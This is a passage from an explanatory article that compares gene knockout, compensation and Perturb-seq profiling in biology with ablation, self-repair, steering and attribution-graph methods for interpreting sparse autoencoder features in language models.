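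Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, tested single-token features, which respond to one word and its variants, only where those features were active. They set each feature to zero, kept the autoencoder's reconstruction error, and measured the change in the model's logit for the feature's word, the score that the model converts into a probability. For comparison, they ablated other features with a similar typical activation.

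The logit fell significantly more than in the comparison group in 178 of 208 layers, across five models and three families of SAEs. But most of the effects were very small.

| Model and SAE family | Layers with a significant effect | Median change in logit | Median change for comparison features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, GemmaScope | 26 of 26 | −0.0024 | −0.00006 |
| Gemma 2 2B, BatchTopK | 24 of 25 | −0.0050 | −0.00006 |
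| Gemma 2 9B, GemmaScope | 42 of 42 | −0.0055 | 0.00000 |
| Gemma 3 1B, GemmaScope | 9 of 26 | −0.0030 | −0.00038 |
| Gemma 3 1B, BatchTopK | 18 of 25 | −0.0270 | −0.00043 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, LlamaScope | 31 of 32 | −0.3744 | −0.00120 |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B, LlamaScope | 28 of 32 | −0.0031 | 0.00000 |

If the other logits stay the same, a change of −0.0024 lowers the odds of the word by 0.24%, and a change of −0.3744 lowers them by 31%. Some features have much larger effects than the median. In the last quarter of Gemma 2 2B's layers, the average change was −0.26 for GemmaScope features, 13 times as large as in the first quarter. Still, for most of these SAEs, it would be more accurate to say that a typical feature contributes slightly than to call it necessary.

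The comparison group may also make the effects look more distinctive than they are. Cho and colleagues matched features by how strongly they activate when active, but measured both groups at the positions where the single-token feature was active. If a comparison feature was inactive there, ablating it had no effect. The logit is also a narrow measure, because it shows whether a feature makes the model more likely to write the word next, but not whether the model's predictions get worse without the feature.

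Cho and colleagues selected features whose directions resemble the word's embedding, and such a direction might raise the word's logit regardless of the feature's role. To control for this, they repeated the test, comparing these features with other features aligned with the embedding to the most similar degree they could find. The single-token features still had significantly larger effects in eight of the nine layers tested, though close matches were scarce.

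The results also depend on the SAE. In layer 22 of Gemma 2 2B, GemmaScope and BatchTopK both have a feature for "al", as in "et al." Ablating the GemmaScope feature lowers the logit by 0.38, compared with 2.72 for the BatchTopK feature, so a researcher could report a moderate effect or a very large one depending on which SAE they used.

### Features with the right direction that never activate

Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, examined a case where ablation has no effect because the feature is never active. Bal trained a toy network to compress 32 known concepts into 8 dimensions, and the network represented 22 of them well. For each of these 22, Bal found the SAE feature with the most similar direction, gave the network inputs containing only that concept, and ablated the feature within the SAE's reconstruction. Bal compared a good SAE, which used 4 active features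 per input, with a deliberately poor one that used 13.

In the good SAE, ablation usually changed the output for the intended concept more than 100 times as much as it changed the outputs for other concepts on average. But 2 of the 22 matched features were never active when their concept was present, even though each had a cosine similarity above 0.999 to its concept.

Bal's headline figure, that up to 77% of matched features are inert, comes from a first run on the poor SAE, in which 17 of 22 never activated. Only one of those 17 met Bal's own standard for a match, a cosine similarity of at least 0.90. A more controlled run counted only features that met the standard, and found 3 inert features out of 18 in the poor SAE and again 2 out of 22 in the good one. In a test on GPT-2 small with a looser standard of 0.5, 1 of 7 matched features was inert.

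All five inert matches in the controlled run had the same cause. The network had represented two concepts as almost exactly opposite directions, and one SAE feature lay along the line they shared. An SAE activation can't be negative, so the feature responded to only one of the two concepts. Bal's matching rule ignored the sign, so it counted the feature as an excellent match for both.

When Bal forced the activation of such a feature below zero, the output for the other concept rose and the remaining outputs hardly changed, so the direction could influence the concept even though ablation had no effect. These results show that this can happen, but they come from one toy model with one training run per SAE, so they don't establish how common it is in language models. Researchers can easily catch the problem by checking how often a feature is active on the test inputs before they ablate it.

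### Steering and overexpression

Biologists can also make a cell produce more of a gene's product than usual, for example by adding extra copies of the gene. This is called overexpression, and its closest counterpart in a network is steering. Steering uses the same formula as ablation, with c set above the feature's normal activation on that token. Both methods can reveal effects that removal misses because the part is inactive or has a backup.

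A protein present at very high levels may bind to molecules that it would otherwise hardly affect. Similarly, a large enough activation can push the model into a state that doesn't occur on ordinary text. A researcher can guard against this by raising the activation in steps, as pharmacologists do with the concentration of a ligand. If a feature's activation never exceeds 3 on ordinary text, an effect at 2.5 may be part of its normal role, but an effect that appears only at 10 is much weaker evidence of that role.

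Researchers can also check ablation results against steering results, because the two methods change a feature's activity in opposite directions. If the probability of a closing bracket falls when researchers ablate a feature, and rises steadily as they increase its activation within the normal range, general damage to the model is unlikely to explain both results.

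## When other parts compensate for the loss

A knockout may have no visible effect because another gene already does the same job (redundancy) or because another gene changes its activity after the loss (compensation).

Suppose a cell needs one unit of some nutrient. In one strain, genes A and B each supply a unit all the time, so either is enough. In a second strain, B supplies nothing until A is deleted, and then supplies one unit. In a third, the nutrient comes from elsewhere and A does nothing. Deleting A leaves all three strains healthy. Deleting both genes starves the first two strains but not the third. To tell the first strain (redundancy) from the second (compensation), a biologist also has to measure B's output before and after deleting A.

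A gene that could compensate for the loss of another does not always do so. Zebrafish have two related muscle genes, *smyd1a* and *smyd1b*. According to *On Zebrafish Disease Models and Matters of the Heart*, fish without *smyd1b* develop muscle disease, and extra *smyd1a* corrects it. But the mutant fish do not make more *smyd1a* on their own.

### Mutant fish that look healthier than expected

In 2015 Andrea Rossi and colleagues compared two ways of removing the protein made by *egfl7*, a zebrafish gene active in developing blood vessels. Embryos had severely malformed vessels after a knockdown with morpholinos, short synthetic molecules that stop cells from using a gene's RNA. Fish with a permanent mutation in the gene had no obvious defects.

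Morpholinos can be toxic or hit the wrong gene, so the mutants might have reflected the gene's role more accurately than the knockdown embryos did. *Beyond Mendelian Inheritance* explains that Rossi's group tested this by giving the morpholino to the mutants, which resisted it. A merely toxic substance would have harmed them too. The emilins, a family of related genes, were also more active in the mutants but not in the knockdown embryos.

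In *Genetic compensation triggered by mutant mRNA degradation*, El-Brolosy, Kontarakis and colleagues (2019) found that the breakdown of the mutant gene's own RNA triggers this response, not the loss of the protein. Many mutations put a premature stop signal in the RNA, and cells destroy such faulty copies. When the team disabled a gene needed for this process, the response disappeared. Giving several kinds of mutant fish normal RNA for the missing protein did not reduce the activity of the related genes. The team also injected normal embryos with RNA that cells quickly break down, and related genes became more active even though no protein was missing.

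El-Brolosy and colleagues could then make knockouts that compensated less. Fish that lacked the whole *egfl7* gene made no *egfl7* RNA, increased emilin expression less and had pronounced vessel defects. Two permanent knockouts of the same gene therefore led to opposite conclusions about whether the fish need it.

Compensation does not explain every mild mutant. *Knockout, Knockdown, and the Schrödinger Paradox* attributes many of the differences between mutants and knockdowns to side effects of morpholinos, and notes that compensation can be present in older fish but absent in younger ones. More activity in a related gene also doesn't prove that the gene replaces the lost one. *Exon-dependent transcriptional adaptation by exon-junction complex proteins Y14/RNP-4 and MAGOH/MAG-1* points out that fish with a mutated *vegfaa* gene make more of the related *vegfab* but still have underdeveloped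 blood vessels.

### Double mutants in yeast

Removing two genes at once can expose both redundancy and compensation. Costanzo, VanderSluis and colleagues (2016), in *A global genetic interaction network maps a wiring diagram of cellular function*, did this for most pairs of yeast genes, building more than 23 million double mutants. Automated equipment crosses mutant strains and grows the resulting double mutants on plates, where the size of each colony shows how well that strain grows.

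Geneticists compare each double mutant's growth with the growth they would expect if the two losses had independent effects. In yeast, the expected rate is usually the product of the single mutants' growth rates. If one mutant grows at 0.8 of the normal rate and the other at 0.9, the expected rate is 0.72. A double mutant that grows at 0.4 has a negative interaction, and one that grows at 0.8 has a positive interaction. In the extreme negative case, two deletions that are each harmless alone kill the cell when combined.

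Costanzo and colleagues found about 550,000 negative interactions and 350,000 positive ones, so only about 4% of the double mutants grew better or worse than expected. Because interactions are rare, a gene's list of partners is quite informative. Costanzo and colleagues mapped the genes, placing those with similar lists close together, and the map's regions matched known processes in the cell. A gene of unknown function that lands among DNA repair genes, for example, is a good candidate for a role in repair. The commentary *mSphere of Influence* credits the map with revealing new functions for poorly understood genes.

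### Backup heads and the Hydra effect

Interpretability researchers first came across compensation in GPT-2 small, while studying sentences such as "When Anna and Tom sat down, Tom passed the salt to", which the model should complete with "Anna". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) measured the gap between the logits of the right and wrong names. They found three attention heads that copy the right name to the output, and called them name movers. When they ablated all three, the gap shrank by only 5%, because eight other heads, the backup name movers, took over much of the copying.

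In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with their own prompts. When they removed the name movers, the gap fell from 2.57 to 2.29, while the backup heads' combined contribution rose from 0.57 to 1.68. When they also held the backups at their normal output, the gap fell by a further 0.57. This is direct evidence that the backups compensated by changing what they did.

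*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found compensation in a 7-billion-parameter model trained without dropout, a method that randomly switches off parts of a network during training. Wang and colleagues had suspected that dropout was the cause, because it would reward a model for having spares. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues ablated one attention layer at a time on 1,209 factual prompts. Often a later attention layer contributed more than before, and late layers of neurons that had been lowering the score (logit) of the model's top answer lowered it less. When the ablated layer was in the middle of the network, these changes offset about 70% of the drop in that score.

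Researchers call such effects self-repair, and Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for them on ordinary text. A head's direct effect is the amount its own output adds to the logit of the correct next token. They defined:

self-repair = change in the logit − change in the head's direct effect

If a head's direct effect is 0.5 and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. Rushing and Nanda found self-repair in models of several families and sizes, but it was incomplete on average. It also varied greatly from token to token, and on some tokens the model did better without the head.

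### How a network compensates with fixed weights

None of these experiments changed any weights. A component's output depends on its input, and ablating an earlier component changes the input of every later one that reads from it. Suppose head A adds 1 to the score for "Anna", and a later component B always adds 1 − s, where s is the score so far. In the intact model, s is 1, so B adds nothing. After the ablation, s is 0, so B adds 1 by the same rule.

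A mutant fish compensates by changing how much RNA its cells make from other genes, and the change can last through its development. A network's response happens within a single forward pass, can occur only in layers after the ablation, and ends when the ablation does. Training the network further after removing a part would be the closest counterpart to the fish's response. Unlike biologists, who cannot hold the rest of an animal fixed, network researchers can freeze every other component at its normal output to see what the ablated one contributed directly.

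Some self-repair involves no substitute. Rushing and Nanda describe neurons that partly cancel what an earlier head wrote. If a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron subtracts 0.7 in response, ablating the head also stops the subtraction. The logit falls by only 0.3, and the formula gives a self-repair of 0.7. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) found that two heads that cancel in this way, unlike the backup heads, accounted for 39% of the self-repair in the name task.

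Normalisation can also compensate for the loss of a head. Before a transformer computes its logits, it divides the residual stream vector by a number proportional to the vector's length. Removing a head's output usually shortens the vector, so the remaining contributions are divided by a smaller number. Suppose a logit of 10 consists of 0.5 from one head and 9.5 from everything else. If ablating the head makes the divisor 2% smaller, the rest becomes 9.5/0.98, or about 9.69, and the logit falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda estimated, as a rough indication, that normalisation made up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on the tokens where that head mattered most.

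### Counterweights in the intact model

Rushing and Nanda doubted that self-repair had a single explanation. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that one explanation covers much of it: the parts that seem to respond to an ablation were already opposing the ablated part. An ordinary ablation gives only one measurement, which cannot distinguish a part that switches on after a loss from one that always responds in proportion to its input, so they changed the signal gradually.

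Their four models judged whether short factual statements were true or false, and in each model one or two neurons carried just over half of the verdict. Ahmad and colleagues moved these core neurons along a scale λ. At λ = 1 a neuron has its normal activation, at −1 it has the activation it would have on a matching statement with the opposite answer, and 0 is halfway. They then measured the contribution E of 81 later directions to the correct verdict and fitted a straight line:

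E = own + γλ

Here "own" is the contribution at λ = 0, and γ is the effect of the core neurons' signal. Of the 81 directions, 68 had a reliable slope, and lines fitted at three values of λ predicted the results at values in between fairly well. A part that switches on only after a loss would have given a flat line followed by a rise. In 52 of the 68, γ was negative, so the direction pushed harder against the verdict as the core signal grew. Ahmad and colleagues call these counterweights. In GPT-2's name task, seven of the ten heads they could test followed the same law, and all seven were counterweights.

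The 52 counterweights come from one task, one token position, and directions chosen because they promote or suppress words about truth, so their share may not hold elsewhere. Normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the response here, much less than Rushing and Nanda estimated. One likely reason is that removing a whole head's output often reduces the norm of the residual stream, whereas swapping a neuron's value may not.

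Parts also oppose each other when nothing has been ablated. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, compared what successive layers add to the residual stream. In five of seven model families, each layer tended to undo part of what the layer before it wrote, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. The pattern was absent early in training and grew over time. When they changed the strength of one layer's output, the next layer's correction changed with it. GPT-2 was one of the two exceptions, so this pattern probably doesn't explain its backup heads.

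If some parts of a model normally oppose others, compensation needs no special purpose. McGrath and colleagues wondered why a model would use parameters to survive damage that it never suffers in use. Wang and colleagues suggest that heads which oppose the right answer may keep the model from being overconfident, since training penalises confident mistakes heavily. In that case, the apparent repair after an ablation is a by-product of the heads' normal role. Similarly, the fish cells in El-Brolosy and colleagues' experiments responded to broken-down RNA whether or not they had lost a protein.

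### Measuring an interaction

Researchers can detect a hidden backup in a network as yeast geneticists do, by removing two parts together. For components A and B, the interaction is the joint effect minus the sum of the single effects:

I(A, B) = L(A and B) − [L(A) + L(B)]

L is the increase in loss after the ablation. Suppose ablating A raises the loss by 0.1 nats, ablating B raises it by 0.1, and ablating both raises it by 1.5. The interaction is then I = 1.5 − (0.1 + 0.1) = 1.3, so most of the damage appears only when both parts are gone. A positive I corresponds to a negative interaction in yeast, because geneticists measure growth rather than damage.

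The table shows invented results for several kinds of pair, where B comes after A.

| Relation between A and B | L(A) | L(B) | L(A and B) | Interaction | B's output when A is ablated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither has a role | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Unchanged |
| Separate roles | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0 | Unchanged |
| Redundant | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.5 | 1.3 | Unchanged |
| B compensates for A | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.5 | 1.3 | Changes to replace A's |
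| B needs A's output | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | −1.5 | Lost |

The interaction distinguishes a useless part from one with a backup, but it does not distinguish redundancy from compensation. To tell those two apart, a researcher can ablate A while freezing B at its normal output, as Gong and colleagues did with the backup heads. With A ablated, freezing B raises the loss if B was compensating but has no effect if B was merely redundant.

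Removing components in pairs can still miss a backup. If three components can each do the whole job alone, removing any two has no effect, and all the pairwise interactions are zero. Only removing all three reveals their role.

### The number of pairs

A set of n parts contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so 6,000 yeast genes form about 18 million pairs. Costanzo and colleagues counted 23 million double mutants because they tested some pairs more than once. An SAE with 65,536 features has about 2.1 billion pairs, and testing each pair on a single batch of text would take 25 days at 1,000 pairs a second. These pairs are all within one layer, where features can be redundant but cannot compensate for each other, because an ablation affects only later layers. A search for compensation between two layers with 65,536 features each involves about 4.3 billion pairs.

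One shortcut is to test only pairs of features that are active on the same token. If 50 features are active, there are just 1,225 pairs to test. But this misses any backup that is inactive until something else is removed. Gong and colleagues prove that this is a general problem. A perfectly dormant backup can have the same activation, gradient and single-ablation effect as an irrelevant part, so no score based on these measurements in the intact model can tell them apart. Such a backup is compatible with Ahmad and colleagues' straight lines. If "own" is 0.5 and γ is −0.5, a counterweight contributes 0 at λ = 1 and 0.5 at λ = 0, where the core neurons no longer distinguish true statements from false ones.

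Gong and colleagues solve this by choosing one set of components and ablating each remaining candidate twice, once with the set present and once with it removed. A candidate's score is how much its effect grows when the set is removed. For the pair above, B's effect grows from 0.1 to 1.5 − 0.1 = 1.4, and the increase of 1.3 equals the interaction. With a larger set, the growth also includes interactions among three or more parts. Each candidate needs two runs, so 65,536 features would need about 131,000 runs instead of billions, but Gong and colleagues have tried the method only on attention heads.

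For the name task, they removed the three name movers and ranked the other 141 heads. A randomly chosen backup head ranked above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best score from the intact model. When they instead removed other sets of three heads, causing similar damage, the figure fell to 40%, so the method was not just finding heads that matter in any damaged model. The method did less well on other tasks. The score agreed with directly measured repair in 11 of 12 tests, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12.

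Gradients can reduce the computation further. A gradient gives the rate at which the loss changes with each activation, so multiplying it by the change an ablation makes to that activation estimates the effect without running the ablation. One backward pass can provide these estimates for all components. Gong and colleagues compared gradient estimates before and after removing the name movers, and the result was almost as good as with real ablations, again about 94%. The estimates rely on effects being linear, so researchers should confirm the most promising candidates by ablating them.

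Both methods require a researcher to choose what to remove first. In the name task, earlier work had already identified the name movers. For an unlabelled feature, a researcher could remove the feature and rank everything in later layers, but doing this for every feature in the dictionary would again involve billions of pairs. Ahmad and colleagues' results suggest a way to shorten the list. The more closely a later direction's input weights matched what a core neuron writes, the larger its γ tended to be, with a rank correlation of 0.73. Researchers can calculate this match from the weights alone and then ablate only the pairs with the strongest matches.

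## Reading function from the full pattern of effects

If a researcher ablates a feature and records only the rise in loss, the result is a single number that many unrelated kinds of damage can produce. Colony size in yeast has the same drawback. A strain may grow slowly because it makes too little protein or because it has trouble copying its DNA. Biologists can tell these cases apart by recording many effects of one intervention. The full list is the part's effect profile, and parts with similar profiles often work together. Costanzo and colleagues built such profiles for yeast genes from millions of double mutants, but biologists can now get a detailed profile from a single knockdown.

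### Recording the activity of every other gene

The method, Perturb-seq, combines knockdowns with measurements of gene activity in single cells. Replogle, Saunders and colleagues (2022), in *Mapping information-rich genotype-phenotype landscapes with genome-scale Perturb-seq*, used it on 9,866 genes, including nearly every gene active in a line of human leukaemia cells. They silenced the genes with CRISPR interference, in which a short guide RNA leads a transcription-blocking protein to a chosen gene. The cells grew together, each with guides for one gene. The team then sequenced the RNA of individual cells to identify the guides each cell carried and measure the activity of its other genes. Including two smaller screens, they collected usable data from more than 2.5 million cells, typically over 100 for each silenced gene.

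Some cells carried guides that target no gene, as a negative control. Of 9,608 knockdowns, 31% significantly changed overall gene activity, compared with 1.9% of the control guides. Hundreds of the knockdowns that changed gene activity hardly affected growth, so a growth test would have missed them.

An invented example with four measured genes shows how researchers compare profiles.

| Silenced gene | Change in gene 1 | Change in gene 2 | Change in gene 3 | Change in gene 4 |
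|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +4 | −2 | 0 | −2 |
| B | +2 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| C | −2 | +4 | −2 | 0 |

Replogle and colleagues compared profiles by their correlation, which depends only on the pattern of changes, not their size. A and B have a correlation of 1, which suggests that they contribute to the same process, even though silencing B has half the effect. A and C have a correlation of −0.67, but a measure of overall damage would group them together because their changes add up to the same total size, 8.

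In the real data, the profiles of genes whose proteins belong to the same known complex had a median correlation of 0.61, compared with 0.10 for all pairs. Replogle and colleagues then tested predictions for ten poorly understood genes. Each gene's profile resembled those of genes needed for one of the two subunits of the ribosome, the structure that builds proteins. Silencing nine of the ten disrupted ribosome production, and each time it affected the subunit predicted from the gene's profile.

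Some similar profiles may still be misleading. About 7.5% of the knockdowns also silenced a neighbouring gene. The team targeted most genes with only one pair of guides, always used together, so they could not check most profiles against a second, independent knockdown of the same gene.

### Placing an unknown gene in the Integrator complex

Integrator is a large complex of proteins that helps cells end transcription and make certain small RNAs, including some needed for splicing (cutting unused stretches out of RNA). Biologists had studied it closely and knew of 14 core members. Replogle and colleagues expected all 14 to have similar profiles, but most of them fell into three separate groups. One contained the members that form the complex's backbone, and another those that cut RNA. The third consisted of INTS10, INTS13 and INTS14, together with C7orf26, a gene of unknown function.

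The similar profiles suggested that C7orf26 works with these three members, but could not establish that the proteins touch. When the team silenced C7orf26 to test this, the INTS10 protein became unstable. When they pulled INTS10 out of cell extracts, the C7orf26 protein came with it, as did the other two members. They also purified a stable complex of all four proteins and proposed renaming the gene *INTS15*.

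Replogle and colleagues established which group C7orf26 belongs to, but not what it specifically contributes. Comparing the profiles of the three groups did not explain their roles, so the team looked at splicing. Silencing the backbone or cutting group badly disrupted splicing, but silencing members of the C7orf26 group did not. A more direct test of how cells make the small RNAs showed the same difference. These results ruled out one likely role for C7orf26.

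The choice of measurements also limits what a profile can distinguish, and a few relevant measurements can be more informative than many general ones. Mitochondria, the compartments that supply most of a cell's energy, have their own small genome with 13 protein-coding genes. When Replogle and colleagues silenced genes for different mitochondrial proteins, the thousands of genes in the nucleus responded in much the same way each time, but the mitochondrial genes responded differently depending on which protein was missing. A program correctly identified the damaged mitochondrial complex 64% of the time from mitochondrial gene activity and 25% of the time from nuclear gene activity.

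Profiles also depend on the type of cell. For the same knockdown, the median correlation between profiles was 0.50 across two screens of the leukaemia cells, but only 0.23 between leukaemia and retinal cells. *A genome-scale single-cell CRISPRi map of trans gene regulation* extends the method to stem cells from many donors, partly because earlier maps covered few kinds of cells.

### Describing a feature by its effect on the output

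The simplest effect profile for an SAE feature lists how much the feature changes the logit of each token in the model's vocabulary. Gemma 2's vocabulary has about 256,000 tokens, so each profile has more entries than there are human genes. The comparison with Perturb-seq is an inference, but interpretability researchers have independently begun to use such profiles.

Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, tried two ways of obtaining one. The faster, VocabProj, does not run the model. It applies the model's last step directly to the feature's direction d:

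w = U × norm(d)

Here norm is the model's final normalisation, and U is the matrix that turns the residual stream into logits. The largest entries of w belong to the tokens that the feature would promote if there were no layers between it and the output. The other method, TokenChange, includes those layers. It runs the model on 32 random passages, repeats the run with the feature held at a high activation, and averages the change in each token's logit. In both methods, a language model then describes the feature based on the most affected tokens.

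Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared these descriptions with ordinary labels based on activating text. To test how well a description captures a feature's effect, they generated texts while amplifying that feature or one of two random features. A language model then had to pick out the texts that matched the description, with a one-in-three chance of guessing correctly. For SAEs on Gemma 2's residual stream, it succeeded with 49% of ordinary labels, 57% of VocabProj descriptions and 55% of TokenChange descriptions. Ordinary labels did better on a test of which inputs activate the feature. Descriptions based on both kinds of evidence generally did best on both tests.

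It helps to know both which text activates a feature and what amplifying the feature does. For example, one feature is active mainly on text about business and competition, and amplifying it makes the model write about war. Its likely role is to promote the idea of war in phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war", which neither observation alone would suggest.

The lists of promoted tokens can also help researchers find a feature's unknown trigger. Gur-Arieh and colleagues collected features that had never been active in a large sample of text, and built prompts from the tokens that each feature promotes or suppresses. These prompts activated 62% of the features from the residual stream, but only 9% of those from the layers of neurons. Most of the successful prompts were a single token after the marker that opens a text. The features they activated were evidently not dead, but such prompts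 may resemble surrogate ligands more than the text that normally activates these features.

Both methods rely on the vocabulary, but some features, such as one that tracks a token's position in a sentence, may not promote any recognisable group of words.

### Features that detect and features that promote

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, gave each feature separate scores for its trigger and its effect. Both start from the 20 tokens that the feature's direction promotes most, calculated as in VocabProj. The input score is the share of the feature's strongest activating tokens that are among these 20. For the output score, they amplify the feature on a neutral prompt, "In my experience," and find whichever of the 20 tokens now ranks highest. If its probability is p, its rank is r and the vocabulary has V tokens, then:

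P = (1 − r/V) × p

output score = P with the feature amplified − P without it

V is about 256,000 for Gemma 2, so the bracket is close to 1 for any token near the top of the ranking. The output score therefore roughly measures how much more likely the model becomes to write one of the expected words next.

Few features in Gemma 2 had both a high input score and a high output score. In the first half of the layers, features typically had high input scores and output scores near zero. In the last third, the pattern was reversed. Features in between tended to score low on both, but they may still matter, because both scores depend on the 20 tokens and can miss a feature whose main effect is on other features.

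The output score can also miss a feature's effect on words other than the expected ones. Feature 9508 in layer 8 is active on the word "primary" and has an input score of 0.82 but an output score of almost zero. When Arad and colleagues amplified it strongly, the model wrote "school" over and over, and at medium strength it wrote about a teacher. They present it as a feature that fails to steer the model, but it does affect the output by promoting words that follow "primary" instead of the word itself.

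For steering, Arad and colleagues recommend discarding features with low output scores. They report that this makes SAE steering two to three times as effective on AxBench, a benchmark where SAEs had ranked poorly. But that comparison uses AxBench's published scores as the baseline. In their own runs on Gemma 2 9B, discarding these features raised the score from 0.29 to 0.55 in layer 20 and from 0.39 to 0.47 in layer 31, so the rest of the improvement must come from other differences in procedure. Simply asking the model to mention the concept scored 1.08 in layer 20.

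*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) found that the features whose activations correlated most strongly with a behaviour were not consistently the best for steering it. Features that pointed in a similar direction to a classifier for the behaviour often steered about equally well, so picking only the top few may leave out other pieces of a split feature.

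### Tracing effects through later features

An effect on the output may pass through many intermediate steps. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) introduced attribution graphs, which trace these steps for one prompt at a time. The features in these graphs come from a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE that reads the residual stream at one layer and predicts what the neurons in that layer and later layers will add to the stream. The transcoder's features can therefore replace the neurons.

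Each node in the graph is an active feature, an input token, a possible output token, or an error term for what the transcoder failed to predict. An edge from a source s to a later feature t has the weight:

A = a × w

Here a is the activation of s, and w is the strength of its connection to t on this prompt. To make these effects additive, Ameisen and colleagues hold attention patterns and normalisation at their values from the original run. Suppose one feature contributes 6 × 0.5 = 3 to a later feature, another contributes 4 × 0.5 = 2, and an error term contributes 1. The later feature's total input is 6, and a sixth of it comes from the error term, which features don't explain.

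Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answered "Austin". The graph suggested that the model reached this answer in two steps. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which then combined with features for naming a capital to promote "Austin". The graph also showed a more direct path from Dallas to Austin.

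Lindsey and colleagues tested the suggested steps in the model itself. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but had little effect on those for naming a capital. Suppressing the features for "capital" weakened the features for naming a capital but had little effect on the Texas features. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California features from another prompt, the model answered "Sacramento". This is the kind of evidence Hu and colleagues recommend, because the researchers predicted which later features would change, which would not, and what the new answer would be.

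The graphs still leave much of the computation unexplained. Lindsey and colleagues found them satisfying for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then the graphs covered only a small part of what the model did. There are several reasons for this:

- **Errors.** The error terms have no incoming edges, so a path that reaches one stops there. Without error terms or frozen attention, the best replacement for a smaller, 18-layer model chose the same next token as the original on only half of the test prompts. Those prompts excluded tokens that the model found very easy or got wrong.
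- **Attention.** The original graphs show what information moved between tokens, but not why the model moved it. If a feature's main role is to direct attention, the graph may show hardly any effect. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, later explained attention patterns through pairs of interacting features and added them to the graphs.
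- **Pruning.** A short prompt can produce millions of edges. With the default settings, Ameisen and colleagues keep about a tenth of the nodes, which lowers the share of the behaviour explained by 20%.
- **Different mechanisms.** The error terms make the replacement match the model's activity exactly on the original prompt, but they don't guarantee that it works in the same way. Researchers have to check this by intervening in the original model.

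Unlike a knockdown profile, an attribution graph divides up the contributions in an intact run. An inactive feature has no outgoing edges because its activation is zero, so a dormant backup will be missing from the graph. Each graph describes only one prompt, so determining a feature's general role requires comparing many graphs.

### When the effect changes with the prompt

Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, examined how consistent a feature's effect is from one prompt to another. In their method, Feature-Effect Geometry Analysis (FEGA), they ablate the same feature in up to 64 contexts where it is active and compare the changes in all the logits. For context c, the removal effect is:

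Δ(c) = L(x̂ − fd, c) − L(x̂, c)

L gives the full list of logits when the model continues from the stated activity in that context. The other symbols are the same as in the earlier formula for ablation within the SAE's reconstruction. A negative entry means the feature was raising that token's logit.

Hoang and colleagues distinguish value-like features, which stand for a fixed piece of information, such as a city's country, from pointer-like features, which support an operation on whatever the prompt supplies, such as copying a word. The effects of pointer-like features might therefore vary more.

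To find pointer-like candidates, the researchers used four tasks on Gemma 2 2B. The model had to copy the word that followed a random sequence earlier in the prompt, match trigger words to labels, complete rules about fictional categories, or translate words after a few examples. They kept features that were active on at least 90% of a task's examples and met a similar requirement across the task's prompt families. They then ablated all of a task's selected features together. As a control, they ablated the same number of other features with similar activation frequency and strength, and repeated this 20 times. The table gives the results for one of their three SAEs, a TopK design.

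| Task | Features removed | Accuracy without them | Average accuracy in controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | 5 | 65.1% | 95.7% |
| Matching words to labels | 9 | 18.4% | 93.6% |
| Completing rules | 22 | 47.1% | 95.7% |
| Translating | 14 | 72.9% | 98.2% |

The test used only examples that the model answered correctly, so accuracy before ablation was 100%. Removing the selected features did more damage than removing the controls in all three SAEs and all four tasks, though sometimes only slightly. In a ReLU SAE, removing five copying features lowered accuracy to 95.7%, compared with 98.3% for the controls. The result shows that the features matter as a group, but not which individual features matter.

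Yet hardly any of these features had a consistent effect on the output. There were 239 selections across the tasks and SAEs, including repeats of features shared by several tasks. FEGA classifies a feature's effects as having one stable direction if their cosine similarity, averaged over every pair of contexts, is at least 0.80. Only three of the 239 selections met this threshold. Another three had effects confined to a few directions, and 74 had diffuse effects, spread over many directions. The other 159 fitted none of the categories.

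A role can be stable without a stable output direction because the correct output changes. Suppose that a copying feature always adds 2 to the logit of the word the model should copy. In three prompts, that word is "apple", "car" and "river". Ablating the feature then has these effects:

| Word to copy | Change for "apple" | Change for "car" | Change for "river" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "apple" | −2 | 0 | 0 |
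| "car" | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| "river" | 0 | 0 | −2 |

Every pair of rows has a cosine similarity of 0, so FEGA would find no shared direction. But in all three results, removing the feature lowers the logit of the word to be copied by 2.

This is possible even though the SAE gives each feature a fixed direction. Ablation always subtracts a multiple of d from the residual stream, but how later layers respond to that change depends on the rest of the prompt. If the feature signals "copy now", a later attention head could use the signal to copy whichever word it attends to. Averaging the logit profile over many prompts, as in TokenChange, would dilute such an effect until it looked like noise.

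Value-like features rarely had one stable direction either. Hoang and colleagues looked for these features with a method that selects features for changing a city's country without changing other facts about it. Only 25 of the 10,632 features with enough data passed the test for a stable direction. However, 14 to 36% had some low-dimensional structure, depending on the SAE, a much larger share than among the pointer-like features.

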